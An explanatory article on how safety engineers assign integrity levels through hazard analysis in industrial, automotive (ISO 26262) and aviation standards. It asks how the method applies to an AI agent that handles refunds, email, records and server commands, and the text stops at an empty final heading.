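# Hazard analysis for AI agents: how to assign an integrity level when one agent does many different tasks

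## What is an integrity level, and why does it start from a hazard analysis?

An integrity level is a grade that engineers assign to a function of a machine or computer system. The level determines how rigorously they must develop and check the function, and they base it on the harm a failure could cause. A car's brakes get a stricter grade than its radio because brake failure could do more harm. Industrial plant, road vehicles and aircraft each have their own scale.

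The idea has begun to interest people who work on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through other software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assurance framework similar to the graded certification used in the aviation and car industries. This kind of grading is harder to apply to agents because engineers who grade an aircraft system know in advance what it is for, while an agent's operator knows which tools the agent has but often learns only later what it does with them.

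### From a function to a grade

The International Electrotechnical Commission's introductory guide to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems with a safety role, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover (IEC, 2004). When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts power to the motor and applies a brake.

The interlock is meant to stop the blade before a hand can reach it, so it fails if the cover comes up and the blade keeps turning. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines the terms for describing what can follow. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the blade. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the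 hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs (here, the blade still turning as a hand goes in), and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. An operator who hears the motor and pulls back therefore lowers the risk, even though the interlock is no better.

The hazard analysis establishes what the function has to do. In IEC's example, the brake must activate if anyone lifts the cover more than 5 mm, and the blade must stop within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how dependable the function has to be. This depends on how badly a failure might injure the operator, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and on how often the operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, from less than once a month to many times a day. Worse injuries and more frequent cleaning both call for a higher level. The function in the example needs safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2, on a scale from 1 to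 4. The level determines which requirements the builders must meet, and higher levels have more rigorous requirements.

Each SIL number corresponds to a band of risk reduction. According to IEC (2022), a SIL 1 function cuts the frequency of the harm by a factor of 10 to 100, SIL 2 by up to 1,000, SIL 3 by up to 10,000 and SIL 4 by up to 100,000. Suppose that a process without protection would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function with a reduction factor of 80, which is in the SIL 1 band, would lower that to one death about every 800 years, without changing the severity of the harm. If the people responsible would tolerate no more than one death in 5,000 years, they would need a factor of 500, and so SIL 2. They can't calculate that 5,000-year limit and have to judge what is tolerable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based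 on the current values of society.

### Why the hazard analysis comes first

The hazard analysis comes first because it defines the function to be graded. The figures of 5 mm and one second come from working out how a hand reaches the blade, not from the motor and brake, and IEC requires the builders to settle them before they design the protective system. The component alone doesn't determine the grade, because the same switch could guard a meat slicer or a paper roller, and the injuries it prevents would be very different.

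IEC cites a study of 34 control system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which attributed 44% primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 20% to changes after commissioning. The sample is small and comes from chemical and petroleum plant and machinery, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. But it is believable that specifications cause more incidents than design and implementation, because a team can flawlessly build a controller to a specification that omits the dangerous case. Engineers call such faults systematic, in contrast to the random failure of a part that wears out. Software doesn't wear out, so its own failures are all systematic. IEC gives the importance of systematic faults as the reason for having SILs.

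The procedure differs by industry. Car makers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which rates hazardous events on the road. Aviation uses functional hazard assessment (FHA). *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, lists FHA as one way to identify failure conditions. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from outside both traditions, to search a control structure for unsafe commands and missing feedback, but it doesn't produce a grade.

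### What the grade describes

An integrity level describes what could happen if a function fails, not how good the software is. If two programs issue refunds for the same shop, one built over months and the other in an afternoon, both have the same required level, though the second probably falls short of it. The car industry has a separate term for the quality of the product. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car standard ISO 26262, defines "ASIL capability" as the capability of a component or system to meet the requirements that come with a given level.

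The most general definition, in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), is that an integrity level is the degree of confidence that a system meets a particular claim about some measure for reducing risk. Each level comes with a set of requirements, and developers justify that confidence by meeting them. Although the definition refers to confidence in a system, engineers can set the level before anyone has written code, because the risk determines how much confidence is needed. The definition also covers security and financial risk, which is useful for software that moves money.

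Engineers disagree about what an assigned level should require of a learned model. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no counterpart to ISO 26262 or the aircraft software standard DO-178C, which can set the appropriate rigour for a given risk.

### Three scales that do not convert exactly

| Scale | Field | Levels, least to most strict | What sets the level |
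|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Electronic safety systems in general; IEC 61508 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far a safety function must reduce a risk |
| Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) | Road vehicles; ISO 26262 | A, B, C, D; below A, "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Development assurance level (DAL) | Aircraft | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure's effects |

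The letters run in opposite directions. D is the strictest ASIL. In aircraft software, according to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, level A corresponds to a catastrophic outcome and level E to no safety effect. The scales also grade different things, which is a more serious problem than the reversed lettering.

In *EUROCAE document 039/ ED-80*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) distinguished SILs from DALs. Under IEC 61508, engineers add a safety function to make a dangerous situation benign, and the SIL limits how often that function may fail. Ladkin treats the SIL as a reliability requirement that does not depend on severity. A DAL reflects the severity of a failure, however rare the failure is. Bridal (2014), replying from Volvo under the same title, accepted most of this but objected to the claim about severity, since Part 5 of IEC 61508 makes the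 degree of injury an important factor in choosing the required SIL. The blade example supports the objection, because the prospect of an amputation raises the grade. A further reply, *SIL upstream and downstream, EUROCAE document 039/ ED-80*, adds that engineers choose a DAL on severity alone, but that the choice leads to reliability claims later. Both schemes therefore involve severity and reliability, at different stages.

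In Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee describe the SIL as having one dimension, the probability of failure. For example, a software component with a SIL 3 certificate for continuous use must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in 10 million per hour. The ASIL has three dimensions. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, regardless of how often it fails. Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avert the harm once the failure has begun. Engineers have made approximate conversion tables, which commonly match ASIL D with SIL 3, but anyone who has a rating on one scale and needs one on another has to analyze the hazards again.

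### An agent with five functions

A language-model agent combines a model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The instructions are the operator's standing orders, and the memory is a record of what the agent has seen and done so far. Tools are programs the agent can call, such as a mail system or a database, and permissions determine what it can do with them. As Al-Refai and colleagues describe it, the agent observes the current state, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and repeats this cycle until it reaches a stopping condition. The model only writes requests. Software outside the model, called a tool gateway, carries them out, limits them or refuses them. Permissions matter as much as the model in a hazard analysis, because an agent that can only read a record cannot damage it, however badly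 it reasons.

An agent function is a kind of task that the operator deploys the agent to do, such as issuing refunds. It differs from the interlock in two ways. The interlock does no cutting; it exists purely to protect. An agent function does the ordinary work, and the danger lies in the work going wrong, which puts it closer to the aviation way of thinking than to the safety functions of IEC 61508. (The tool gateway, when it refuses a request, is much more like an interlock.)

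An agent function is also open-ended. IEC can state the interlock's whole job in a sentence. An operator can name an agent's functions but cannot list everything each one will include, because requests arrive in ordinary language and a tool such as a command line accepts an enormous range of commands. Al-Refai and colleagues observe that agents can also create and execute new sequences of actions. A step that looks harmless in a review may do damage when it follows another step in a sequence the reviewers did not consider. Errors can also build up from one cycle to the next, and some actions have irreversible effects.

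Integrity levels are hard to apply to AI agents. ISO/IEC/IEEE restrict the definition of levels to areas with substantial relevant experience, which the people defining them must understand well. Aircraft and cars meet this requirement, but agents that act on live business systems have a short record and probably don't meet it yet. Where there is less experience, ISO/IEC/IEEE give more weight to assurance cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system meets its claims.

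In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company that sells to the public runs an operations agent with five functions.

| Agent function | What the agent works on | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise support tickets | Customers' messages | It leaves out the actual complaint |
| Email customers | The company's outgoing mail | It sends one customer's details to another |
| Issue refunds | The payment system | It pays the same refund hundreds of times |
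| Edit customer records | The customer database | It overwrites correct addresses with wrong ones |
| Run commands on production servers | The machines behind the live service | It deletes live data |

A poor summary may waste a few minutes, while a bad command could stop the company trading, so it would be natural to give the functions different levels. The terminology seems to allow this. Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reproduces IEC's text, assigns a SIL to the individual safety function, not to the equipment that performs it.

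But the same model performs all five functions, under the same instructions and often with the same text in memory. ISO distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure in vehicle systems, and both have counterparts in an agent. In a common cause failure, a single cause directly makes two or more elements fail. If the model misreads "do not close my account", for example, the summary, the email and the record edit can all be wrong. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. The agent might save a wrong summary to its memory, read it back later and issue a refund because of it.

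When functions that share a safety system need different integrity levels, IEC requires the whole system to meet the requirements of the highest level, unless the builders have implemented the functions with sufficient independence. Under this rule, the company would have to build its ticket summariser as rigorously as the function that runs commands on its servers, because the same model does both.

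## How does ISO 26262 turn a hazard into a level?

To apply that rule to its agent, the company first needs a level for each of the five functions. Car makers get their levels from HARA, the hazard analysis that Part 3 of ISO 26262 places near the start of development. ISO published the current edition of Part 3 in December 2018 and now lists it for revision. Analysts start with a description of what a vehicle function should do and finish with a short list of safety goals, each with an ASIL.

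HARA covers only physical injury caused by a malfunction in an electrical or electronic system. It excludes lost money and damaged reputations. It also excludes accidents in which the system does exactly what its designers intended, because ISO leaves nominal performance out of the standard.

### From an item to a hazardous event

A HARA analyses an "item", which is a vehicle-level function, such as steering, braking or cruise control, together with the systems that carry it out. According to Kugler Maag's *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment acc. to ISO 26262:2018*, a consultancy's guide to the procedure, each item needs its own HARA. The item definition describes the function's normal behaviour, its limits and what it interacts with, but not the hardware or software. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, adds that the system behind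 an item must contain at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator.

Few real HARAs are public. The US Federal Transit Administration wanted to compare its ratings for transit buses with those for cars, but found that most car makers keep theirs private for competitive and liability reasons. A detailed public example is the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center's analysis of a generic lane-centering system, done for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The system's sensors find the lane markings, and its controller calculates how far the car has strayed from its path and sends a correction request to the steering or brakes.

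The Volpe analysts went through the system's functions and asked how each could go wrong. For the function that requests a steering correction, the appendices to the NHTSA study list six malfunctions: the controller makes no request, requests too much, requests too little, requests intermittently, requests while the system is off, or keeps requesting the same amount. These lead to just two hazards, in which the car leaves its lane because the system steers too little or too much. The study identified five hazards in all, and the other three were an unexpected loss of lane centering, a bad handover between driver and system, and interference with other vehicle systems.

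A hazard's rating depends on the situation, because leaving the lane is more dangerous in front of a truck than on an empty road. The analysts therefore listed operating situations, using four speed bands, six types of road, whether pedestrians were present, and whether the driver was doing something such as changing lanes. Some of the 96 combinations make no sense, such as very high speed on a local road, and the final list had 48 situations. Analysts rate each "hazardous event", which is a hazard in a particular situation.

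### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, each hazardous event gets a class for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The classes are the same in the 2011 edition, which Volpe used, and the 2018 edition, which the Federal Transit Administration used.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
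| 1 | Light and moderate injuries: over 10% chance of AIS 1–6 | Very low probability | Simply controllable: 99% or more can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable: over 10% chance of AIS 3–6 | Low: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% or more can avoid harm |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain: over 10% chance of AIS 5–6 | Medium: 1–10% of operating time | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: under 90% can avoid harm |
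| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10% of operating time, or almost every drive | (no such class) |

AIS is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades single injuries from 1 to 6. An event with more than a 10% chance of causing a grade 5 or 6 injury is rated S3, even if death is unlikely.

Analysts can rate exposure by duration or by frequency. Kugler Maag recommends duration, as a share of operating time, for faults that do harm at once, such as headlights going out at night. It mentions 400 hours a year as a common assumption for a car, so E3 would mean 4 to 40 hours a year. For a fault that stays hidden until something else happens, such as a dead airbag, analysts estimate how often the situation arises. The choice can change the rating. A commuter who drives over a railway crossing on every trip spends far less than 1% of operating time on it, which is E2 by duration but E4 by frequency.

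The controllability scale is counterintuitive because C3 means the least control. The person who might avert the harm is usually a driver, but a pedestrian who can jump out of the way also counts. Electronic Design quotes the 90% threshold for C2 from Annex B of the standard, and the 99% threshold for C1 follows from the tenfold step between classes. In the same article, Hobbs and Lee point out that the wording doesn't specify which drivers to sample or how often someone must succeed to be "usually" able to avoid harm.

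These percentages are guidance, because ISO labels Annex B "informative". Under the standard, analysts who have reasonable doubt about a class should choose the higher one, as Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke explain in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). They also point out that companies have a reason to prefer lower ASILs, because higher ones require much more work. ISO 26262 requires an independent review of each HARA, though this doesn't guarantee that two teams would agree.

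### The table and its arithmetic

Analysts look up the three classes in a table, which NHTSA reproduces in full.

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
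| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach describes a shortcut. If any class is zero, the result is QM. Otherwise, the sum of the three class numbers determines the level: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, half are QM and only one is D.

Adding the class numbers works because the scales are roughly logarithmic. One step of exposure or controllability stands for about a tenfold change in probability, so adding them is like multiplying the probabilities. If a situation is ten times rarer but people are ten times more likely to fail to avoid harm in it, the level stays the same. Giving severity the same weight per step is a value judgment, because severity isn't a probability. A possibly fatal event (S3, E2, C3) gets the same level, ASIL B, as a probably survivable one in a situation ten times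 as common (S2, E3, C3).

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives inadvertent airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D, brake light failure as an example of ASIL B, and failure of the rear lights on both sides as an example of ASIL A.

### Rating a car that steers too far

Suppose a car is travelling at over 130 km/h on an undivided highway. While the driver is changing lanes, the lane-centering system steers too far, into oncoming traffic. The Volpe analysts rated this S3 because a head-on collision at that speed can kill, E2 because drivers spend little time in that situation, and C3 because few drivers could recover. The three numbers add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

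The next table changes that event. The first three rows come from the NHTSA appendices and the rest are hypothetical.

| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original event | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Same road and speed, but the driver is staying in lane | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| The driver is staying in lane at 100–130 km/h on a divided highway | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
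| Original event, but 90% of drivers can recover | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |
| Original event, but 99% of drivers can recover | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Original event, but the occupants would probably survive | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | A |
| Original event, but the injuries would be light or moderate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | QM |

A hazard rated QM can still cause a fatal accident, as in the fifth row, where the level is low because most drivers would avoid the accident. The level also depends on the type of malfunction. In the original situation, the analysts gave C0 to a system that steers too little, presumably because a driver who is changing lanes is already steering. That makes it QM, even though the road and speed are the same.

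The analysts then gave each hazard the highest level it received in any situation. They rated excessive steering B for the original event but D on an ordinary divided highway, so it became ASIL D.

The analysts wrote a safety goal for each hazard, a top-level requirement that states what must not happen without saying how to prevent it. The goal for excessive steering, rated ASIL D, is to prevent a steering adjustment so large that the car leaves its lane or the road. Analysts may merge similar goals, but the merged goal takes the highest level among them. Kugler Maag expects a HARA to end with fewer than ten safety goals. Engineers then derive detailed requirements from the goals, and each requirement inherits the highest level among the goals it helps meet, unless the engineers split that level between independent, redundant elements.

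### Why the failure rate and the safety mechanisms stay out

None of the three scales, including exposure, measures how often the item fails, since the ASIL is there to control that failure rate. If analysts lowered the ASIL because they expected few failures, developers would face weaker requirements, and there would be less reason to expect few failures. Analysts also assign the ASIL before anyone has built the system, and a design error in software has no failure rate they could look up.

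Once the level is assigned, it determines the permitted rate of random hardware failures. Schildbach gives targets of 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL C and B.

*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) argues the opposite, recommending that analysts consider how often the hazard occurs to avoid unnecessarily high ratings and their cost. Its cruise control reached ASIL C in some cases, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads, even though the triggers for the hazard were rare. This is partly a fair complaint about how the analysts chose situations. Driving fast on a city road with cruise control is rare, and analysts can reflect that by rating this situation instead of city driving in general. But if they lower the level because the malfunction itself is rare, their reasoning is circular.

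Situation and failure are harder to separate when the situation causes the failure. Fog, for example, can make a road dangerous and also blind a car's camera. ISO 21448 is a companion standard on hazards that arise even when nothing malfunctions. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), it describes exposure as the probability of encountering "triggering conditions". This description seems closer to how a language model goes wrong, since an oddly worded message can be both the situation and the cause of the error.

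Analysts also rate the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, according to Schranner and colleagues. Suppose the lane-centering system has a limiter that caps the steering force. If the analysts took the limiter into account, they might rate excessive steering as QM. The developers could then build the limiter to ordinary standards, even though nobody had shown that it was reliable enough to justify the lower rating. If the analysts rate the item without the limiter, excessive steering is ASIL D, and the limiter has to meet requirements that follow from that rating.

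Measures outside the item can count towards controllability, but only if they are independent. The Federal Transit Administration explains that no common failure may affect both the item and the measure. In an example from NHTSA, the hazard of a car turning unexpectedly may get a lower ASIL in an analysis of the brakes than in one of the steering, because those analysing the brakes assume that the driver can still steer. The boundary of the item therefore affects the level. A tool gateway that blocks large refunds would not count towards controllability if it were part of the agent, but it might if it were a separate and independent system.

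### What the method takes for granted

HARA needs an item with a boundary and a clear definition of correct behavior. "Too much steering" makes sense because there is a right amount. Schildbach notes that automated vehicles meet so many combinations of roads, weather, animals and other drivers that the number of requirements grows very large and may become infinite. He suggests restricting the vehicle to specific, well-defined environments. The problem is worse for an agent that emails customers, because there is no list of correct emails to measure a deviation against.

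Analysts also need a finite list of situations and some idea of how common each one is. The German car industry association publishes a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes, although Kugler Maag stresses that such lists are not binding. Exposure depends on where the vehicle operates. A steep hill may be rare for the average car but part of every trip for a particular bus. The Federal Transit Administration rated excessive acceleration ASIL C in adaptive cruise control but ASIL A in automated parking, which operates at low speed.

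Even with good data, analysts have to decide where one situation ends and the next begins. Suppose fast driving on divided highways takes up 20% of operating time. That is E4, which with S3 and C3 gives ASIL D. If the analysts split this driving into ten equal parts by weather, light and traffic, each part takes up 2%. That is E3, so each part gets ASIL C, although neither the car nor the road has changed. The Federal Transit Administration warns against inappropriately lowering the ASIL in this way. Later steps don't correct the mistake, because a safety goal takes the highest level among its events rather than a total. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require quantifying the net risk of the whole system.

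Finally, the method assumes a driver whose reactions researchers can study. The Volpe analysts cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. Because drivers reportedly misuse partial automation, the analysts rated its hazards twice, once for attentive drivers and once for inattentive ones. Four of the five hazards were ASIL B and one was D when drivers were attentive, but all five were D when they were not. A hazard at S3, E4 and C1 adds up to 8, which is ASIL B. When the driver stops watching, C1 becomes C3 and the sum rises to 10, which is ASIL D.

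NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for automated vehicles, and the analysts assumed C3 for the most automated ones. Hobbs and Lee conclude that every safety-related component of a driverless car would have to be ASIL D. This is an overstatement, since an event at S1, E4 and C3 is only ASIL B. But without a driver, only milder injuries or rarer situations can lower the level. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes measures of "transferability" and "predictability" as supplementary evidence for the controllability class, drawn partly from tests with deliberately injected faults and from studies of human observers.

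An agent's operator has to decide who, if anyone, fills the driver's role. If the agent issues a refund before anyone sees it, C3 seems right. If an employee approves each refund, the controllability class depends on whether the employee actually reads the requests, and the case for rating inattentive approvers separately is as strong as it was for inattentive drivers.

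## How does aviation's functional hazard assessment set a level?

In a functional hazard assessment (FHA), analysts work out what would happen to an aircraft and the people in it if a function failed. They put the worst credible effect into one of five severity classes, and the class determines the development assurance level (DAL). FHA has no counterpart to HARA's three-way table. Analysts don't score exposure, and they consider whether the pilots could cope as part of severity.

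The legal basis in the United States is section 25.1309, a regulation for large aircraft. The FAA guidance describes one accepted way to comply with it. The detailed procedure comes from two industry documents published by SAE International in 2023. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* covers development as a whole, and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* covers the safety assessment.

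### From functions to failure conditions

An FHA is mostly expert judgment recorded in a table. According to *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment*, a NASA paper, specialists list the functions, the phases of operation, the failure conditions, their effects and any mitigations. They do this early in the project, for the whole aircraft and for its systems.

At aircraft level, the functions are what the aircraft must do, regardless of which equipment does it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* lists six in an example adapted from ARP4761: control thrust, control the flight path, determine orientation, determine heading and position, control the aircraft on the ground, and control the cabin environment. Analysts then divide these into narrower functions. For example, decelerating on the ground is part of controlling the aircraft on the ground.

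For each function, the analysts derive failure conditions. A failure condition is a state, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or people in a particular flight phase and set of circumstances. Deceleration, for example, can fail completely, work only partly, or happen when unwanted, each with or without a warning to the crew. The Ministry's example gives three phases in which the aircraft needs to decelerate: taxi, landing and rejected takeoff, when the pilots abandon a takeoff and brake to a stop. For unwanted braking, analysts must add the ordinary takeoff run, when braking could keep the aircraft from reaching flying speed.

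At system level, the analysts look at the equipment that performs the function, such as wheel brakes, spoilers on the wings and thrust reversers. Losing the wheel brakes may be less serious if the other systems still slow the aircraft, and the FAA lets analysts count this as an alleviating factor. But one fault can affect several systems, as in an FAA example where a broken hydraulic line in the brakes also affects the spoilers. Failure conditions that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic together, so the FAA tells analysts to examine each function alongside the others that the same system performs. Analysts doing an FHA of the company's operations agent would have to do the same, because one model performs all five functions.

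### The five classes

The FAA defines the classes by their effects on the aircraft, its occupants and its flight crew. The last column gives the corresponding DAL in the SAE scheme.

| Class | Aircraft | Occupants | Flight crew | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect | Inconvenience | No extra workload | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slightly more workload | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
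| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more workload | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too overloaded or distressed to be reliable | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

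If a failure's effects fall into different classes, the failure takes the most severe class, according to CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), an agreement between the American, European, Brazilian and Canadian regulators.

The probabilities are averages over the whole life of an aircraft type, and each limit applies to one failure condition. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million flight hours. A hazardous condition at its limit would occur about nine times in the life of the fleet. A catastrophic condition at its limit would have an expected count of 0.09, so it would probably never occur. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition.

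A probability limit works for parts that fail at random, but not for mistakes in requirements or code. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively to find its mistakes. For a complex one they can't, so the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned set of checks whose rigour depends on severity. EASA, the European regulator, described the connection in a reply to Airbus, which had objected to treating the assignment of a DAL as a safety objective. In EASA's view, a target such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. DAL A therefore means that developers have searched for errors as thoroughly as the scheme requires. It doesn't mean that anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours. (EASA also lets developers take credit for a system's architecture, which can lower the DAL of independent elements.)

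### An aircraft that cannot slow down

The UK Ministry of Defence classifies a complete loss of deceleration in four situations. The DALs here follow from the classes.

| Phase | Does the crew know? | Effect | Class | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing or rejected takeoff | No | The aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic | A |
| Landing | Yes | The crew picks a more suitable airport, alerts its emergency services and prepares the occupants for an overrun | Hazardous | B |
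| Taxi | No | The aircraft hits a terminal, vehicle or another aircraft at low speed | Major | C |
| Taxi | Yes | The crew steers clear of obstacles | No safety effect | E |

The Ministry's page labels all four failures "unannunciated", meaning the crew gets no warning. This must be a mistake in the two rows marked "yes" here, because in both the crew responds before the failure does any harm.

The brakes are equally useless in all four rows, but the rows differ in the aircraft's speed and in what the crew can do about the failure. A warning before landing gives the pilots time to choose a longer runway, which lowers the class from catastrophic to hazardous. During taxi, a warning removes the safety effect altogether. Developers still have to build the deceleration function to DAL A, because its worst failure condition is catastrophic.

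Classifying a partial failure takes more calculation. CATA sets the minimum class by the speed at which the aircraft leaves the runway: catastrophic above 60 knots, hazardous above 30 and up to 60, and major at 30 or below. Suppose an aircraft begins braking at 130 knots, and full braking would stop it in 60% of the remaining runway. If a failure leaves only a fraction *f* of full braking, and *f* is below 0.6, the aircraft can't stop in time. Assuming constant deceleration, it leaves the runway at 130 × √(1 − *f*/0.6) knots.

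| Deceleration that remains | Speed at the end of the runway | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 24 knots | Major |
| 50% | 53 knots | Hazardous |
| 33% | 87 knots | Catastrophic |

A small difference in braking can move the failure into another class, and CATA warns analysts not to treat the thresholds as absolute. Regulators disagreed about the thresholds for years. Under the FAA's earlier policy, an uncontrolled excursion at about 30 knots or more was catastrophic and a slower one was hazardous, unless the manufacturer could justify something else. The overrun at 53 knots would have been catastrophic under that policy but can be hazardous under the 2024 agreement. The regulators began work on the discrepancy in 2017, and CATA reports that the discrepancy had contributed to design changes in aircraft. The disagreement shows that severity classes are partly conventions, even in a mature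 field. Lack of experience can't explain it, because running off a runway is one of the most common kinds of aviation accident.

### Warnings and the crew's ability to cope

Because a warning can lower a failure's severity class, the FAA treats loss of the warning as a separate failure condition and classifies it as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Analysts also have to consider the warning and the failure together. Suppose the brakes just meet the hazardous limit, failing on landing once in 10 million flight hours. Without a warning, the same failure is catastrophic, and the limit is once in a billion flight hours. So the warning may be missing in at most one in 100 of those failures, and no single fault may disable both the brakes and the warning. Analysts also have to assess false alarms.

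CATA notes that some aircraft suppress certain alerts at certain speeds during takeoff to keep the crew's workload down. The crew may therefore be warned of a failure at one speed but not at another, and analysts have to examine both cases.

The crew affects the classification in two ways. Extra workload is itself a harm, and it is classed as hazardous when pilots can no longer perform their tasks accurately or completely. Pilots can also reduce the harm to everyone else by responding well, which HARA scores separately as controllability. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the credit for the crew's response is closer to all or nothing. Analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and the response doesn't overload them. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The response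 must not require exceptional skill or strength, and the FAA says it shouldn't replace sound system design.

This assumption failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS flight control software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as major, according to an extract from the Lion Air accident report in satcom.guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an engineer's blog post. The post argues that the malfunction should have been classified as hazardous because MCAS could activate repeatedly, and that this class would have required a dual-channel, fail-safe design. It partly blames reliance on unproven pilot responses.

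The blog post benefits from hindsight, but accident investigators found a similar problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. FAA guidance had allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several simultaneous alerts. A wrong assumption about the pilots can therefore lead to a class that is too low, so that developers meet its requirements and still build an unsafe system.

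Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify that the system provides the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the response in time. Complex situations may need simulator or ground tests. If a company wanted similar credit for an employee who approves its agent's refunds, it would have to show that the employee can spot a bad refund during a normal day's work.

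### Why rare use does not lower the level

Rejected takeoffs are rare, but losing the brakes without warning during one is still catastrophic. HARA's exposure class could lower the level for this reason, but FHA makes no reduction for rarity. A function that pilots need once in thousands of flights gets the same DAL as one they use on every flight if the worst credible effects of failure are equally severe.

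The FAA also doesn't let manufacturers average the probability of a failure over the whole flight if the failure matters only in one phase. Suppose an aircraft's brakes have a five in a billion chance of failing catastrophically during landing, and its average flight lasts 10 hours. Averaged over the flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would meet the limit. But the FAA requires analysts to divide the probability per flight by one hour instead of 10, which gives five in a billion per hour and exceeds the limit.

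The rarity of a condition can still count in some probability calculations. If an aircraft is designed to land in very low visibility, analysts normally set the probability of encountering it to 1. CATA likewise requires them to assume a crosswind of at least 10 knots. For stronger winds, they may combine the probability of the wind with that of the system failure. This can help a manufacturer meet the numerical limit, but it doesn't lower the crash's severity class.

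A single protective system, such as fire suppression in a cargo hold, is a partial exception. Its failure does no immediate harm unless there is a fire, but the FAA requires any single failure that disables it to meet at least the criteria for a major condition. A fire combined with a failed system can be classified as more severe.

*FHA Chapter 3 Examples*, Eurocontrol's guidance for air traffic systems, bases the classification on the worst *credible* case rather than the worst imaginable one. CATA lets analysts assume that the airport is properly maintained and has no buildings or vehicles beside the runway for the aircraft to hit. Such assumptions matter more in FHA than in HARA because the level in FHA depends almost entirely on severity.

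Leaving out exposure makes rarely used functions expensive to develop, but it also stops analysts from lowering the level by splitting one common situation into many rare ones, as they can in HARA. In FHA, dividing landings by weather or time of day leaves the worst landing just as severe. Analysts could still split one failure condition into ten and give each its own one-in-a-billion limit. That would loosen the total limit, but the DAL would stay the same.

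### What analysts must know before they start

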